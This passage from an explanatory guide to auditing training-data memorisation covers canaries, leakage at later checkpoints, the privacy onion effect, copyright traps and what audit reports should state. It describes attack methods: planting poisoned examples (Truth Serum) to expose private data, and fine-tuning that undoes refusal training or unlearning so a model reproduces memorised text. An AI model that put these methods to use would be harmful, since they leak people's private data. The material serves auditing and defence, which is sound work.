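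The 2026 canary experiments measured memory of a particular wording, and in them shared words also mattered much more than shared meaning. Chang and colleagues, who measured confidence in facts as well as in the original sentences, found that in the long run rewording a passage taught a model about as much as repeating it exactly. An auditor checking whether a model memorised a letter's wording should therefore group texts that share its words, while one worried about a fact in the letter should also look for paraphrases.

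### Confident outputs with no match

High confidence is an unreliable sign of copying, because a model can be very confident in text that does not appear in its training data. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested Pythia-6.9B, whose training data is public. They prompted it with extracts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects and collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41 per cent of the 4,701 runs had an exact match in the training data, ranging from 25 per cent for nuclear physics to 67 per cent for drugs.

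The figure of 59 per cent unmatched is probably too high. The search tool split text into tokens differently from Pythia, so it may have missed some matches, and it did not search for near-copies. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, which can raise the model's confidence without memorisation.

The researchers also calculated the probabilities at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which raises the probability of the most likely tokens. If only two tokens were possible, a probability of about 0.82 in the model's unadjusted output would become 0.9 at this temperature.

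Even a match may not identify a source. About 20 per cent of the runs matched fewer than 50 places in the training data, few enough to check by hand. Most of the other matches were common phrases.

### Text that the prompts do not bring out

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that an audit can measure only what leaks from a model, which may be less than the model has memorised. Whether a text leaks can also depend on what the model trains on after that text.

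In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) added email addresses to Wikipedia text, each appearing only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. After each tenth of training, they gave the model 25,000 random prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. The model did not produce some addresses just after training on them, but did produce them at a later checkpoint. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the addresses the model memorised.

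The cause was usually other text containing the same names. Across 30 checkpoints and five repeated runs, the researchers found 177 such addresses. When they removed text with overlapping names from the preceding stretch of training and repeated that stretch, only 10 of the addresses still appeared, which is good evidence of an effect between examples.

A small change in confidence can be enough to make a model write an address it didn't write before. Suppose that after "john." a model gives "smith" a probability of 0.45 and "mccarthy" 0.40. If it always writes the most likely token, it will never write "mccarthy" after this prompt. Training on another page about a McCarthy could reverse the order, and the model would then write an address that had seemed safe.

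Later training, such as refusal training or unlearning, can also stop a model from reproducing a text without removing the text from the model, and further fine-tuning may make the model reproduce it again. *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, a blog post critical of AI companies, reports on a paper in which fine-tuning made leading models reproduce much more text from copyrighted books than earlier work had shown.

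Fine-tuning is a powerful test of memorisation, but it needs a control because it can teach the model the text being investigated. An auditor should keep that text and its near-copies out of the fine-tuning data, and apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never trained on the text. If both models reproduce the text, the result provides little evidence about the original training.

### Removing some examples can expose others

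If an auditor advises a developer to delete the examples that are easiest to detect, other examples can become easier to detect. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) showed this with image classifiers. The researchers ran the LiRA membership attack on CIFAR-10, removed the 5,000 most exposed of its 50,000 training images, and retrained. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of images, the attack originally found 1.5 per cent of all the training images, but only 0.1 per cent of the 45,000 that would remain. After retraining on those 45,000 alone, it found 0.6 per cent of them.

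Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The model was also not simply using freed capacity to memorise other images, because adding 5,000 unrelated, randomly labelled images did not reverse the increase in exposure. A few similar images could hide another's contribution. For ten strongly affected images, removing just 25 chosen neighbours produced more than half the increase in exposure caused by removing all 5,000.

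Counterfactual memorisation is the gap in confidence between models trained with and without an example, and it can depend on similar examples in the training data. Suppose models give a sentence in a private letter a probability of 0.90 if they trained on the letter and 0.80 if they did not, because a forum post contains nearly the same sentence. The log-probabilities differ by only 0.12. If the developer deletes the post and the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.10, the gap grows to 2.14. Deleting the post makes the model trained on the letter slightly less confident in the sentence, but it also makes it much easier to tell whether a model trained on the letter.

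Borkar and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They deleted every email address the model produced, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. New addresses appeared, and they stopped appearing only after four rounds. The model was already fairly confident in these addresses before the deletions.

This confirms that an audit can become out of date when the data changes, but it is weaker evidence that the deleted addresses had been hiding the others. Unlike in the image experiment, deleting random addresses also exposed new ones. For comparison, the researchers retrained five models on the unchanged data in its original order, and these revealed fewer addresses. But deleting addresses shifts the text after them, which changes how the training procedure divides it into blocks. This alone could change which addresses the model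 memorises.

### Planting text to expose a secret

An attacker can increase the effect of someone else's training example by planting other examples in the data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) chose planted examples that would make the model's confidence in a target text depend as much as possible on whether that text was in the training data. Planting more copies of the target text would not help, because the model would then be confident in it whether or not the original was there.

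They illustrate this with a classifier that labels an image by majority vote among its three nearest neighbours in the training data. The attacker plants two exact copies of the target image, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly, and a slightly altered copy with the wrong label. If the target was already in the training data, the three nearest neighbours are the target and its two exact copies, and the correct label wins by two votes to one. If it was not, the altered copy takes its place and the wrong label wins. The classifier's answer therefore reveals whether the target was in the training data.

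The attack also worked on neural networks, though less cleanly. On CIFAR-10, eight planted images raised the share of targets it detected from 7 to 59 per cent, with false alarms held at 0.1 per cent. Finding a secret six-digit number by blind guessing would take about 500,000 guesses. An attacker using a language model trained on Wikipedia text needed a median of 9,018, and 64 planted sentences cut that to 230.

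Borkar and colleagues more recently tested a related effect without an attacker. They fine-tuned ten language models on growing sets of email addresses, each containing all the addresses in the previous set. With random sampling, the model trained on the full set produced more than seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. One possible reason is that the model produced email addresses more often, which gave every memorised address more chances to appear. The main experiments used a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in today's much larger models.

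An audit's low-risk result may not hold for the next version of the model if strangers can plant text in the training data before then. A differential privacy guarantee would still hold.

### Are canaries like ordinary text?

Surprising text produces larger updates, so an audit that uses an unusual canary can overestimate how much a model learns from one exposure to ordinary text. If only two tokens are possible at a position, and the learning rate and gradient similarity are held fixed, the one-step estimate of the correct token's gain in log-probability is proportional to (1 − its probability)². By this estimate, a token with a probability of 0.1 gains 81 times as much log-probability as one with a probability of 0.9.

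Experiments with copyright traps support the same conclusion. A copyright trap is a made-up passage that a writer hides in their own work to test later whether a model was trained on that work. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) found that traps with higher perplexity tended to be easier to detect after training. The easiest traps to detect had much higher perplexity than ordinary passages of the same length.

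Canaries can also understate a risk. A canary that appears once has no near-copies, so the model may never reproduce it. An ordinary paragraph might have hundreds of near-copies and be easy to extract, even though removing any one of them would make no difference. Results for a unique canary are therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will reproduce a widely copied news article.

Some findings carry over from one kind of canary to another. Shilov and colleagues found that the effect of a near-copy relative to an exact copy was similar for canaries ranging from ordinary prose to unlikely text. But to estimate the average effect on ordinary documents, an auditor should insert real documents at random, as Banaei and colleagues did.

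### What an audit report should state

An audit report should say which of three claims it makes, because each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Presence: the text was in the training data | A search of the data, or a membership test with known error rates |
| Cause: training on the text made the model more confident in it | Models trained with and without the text under otherwise equal conditions |
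| Extractability: someone can get the model to produce the text | Successful attempts, with the prompts and the number of tries |

The choice of comparison model can change the result considerably. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, an auditor who compared the runs with and without the inserted documents, but ignored the gains of papers left out of both, would have nearly tripled the estimated effect of inserting an arXiv paper. An audit report should also name the exact model and dataset version, since adding or removing other people's data can change the result.

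The audit report should explain how the auditor searched for near-copies and whether the comparison removed one copy or the whole group. If the suspect text has many near-copies in the training data but the excluded texts used to measure false alarms have none, the real risk of a false alarm will be higher than the reported one.

A report on extraction should list the prompts, the sampling settings and any fine-tuning. If 25,000 random prompts all fail, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.012 per cent of prompts of the same kind would succeed. That limit does not apply to prompts that quote the beginning of the text.

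Suppose an auditor finds the private letter and two near-copies in the training data, and models retrained without any of the three are much less confident in the letter's main paragraph. The auditor can report that the three together raised the model's confidence, but not how much the letter contributed by itself. To measure that, the auditor would have to retrain without the letter while keeping the two near-copies. Suppose also that none of 25,000 random prompts produces the paragraph. The auditor can report that these prompts failed, but not that the letter is impossible to extract.
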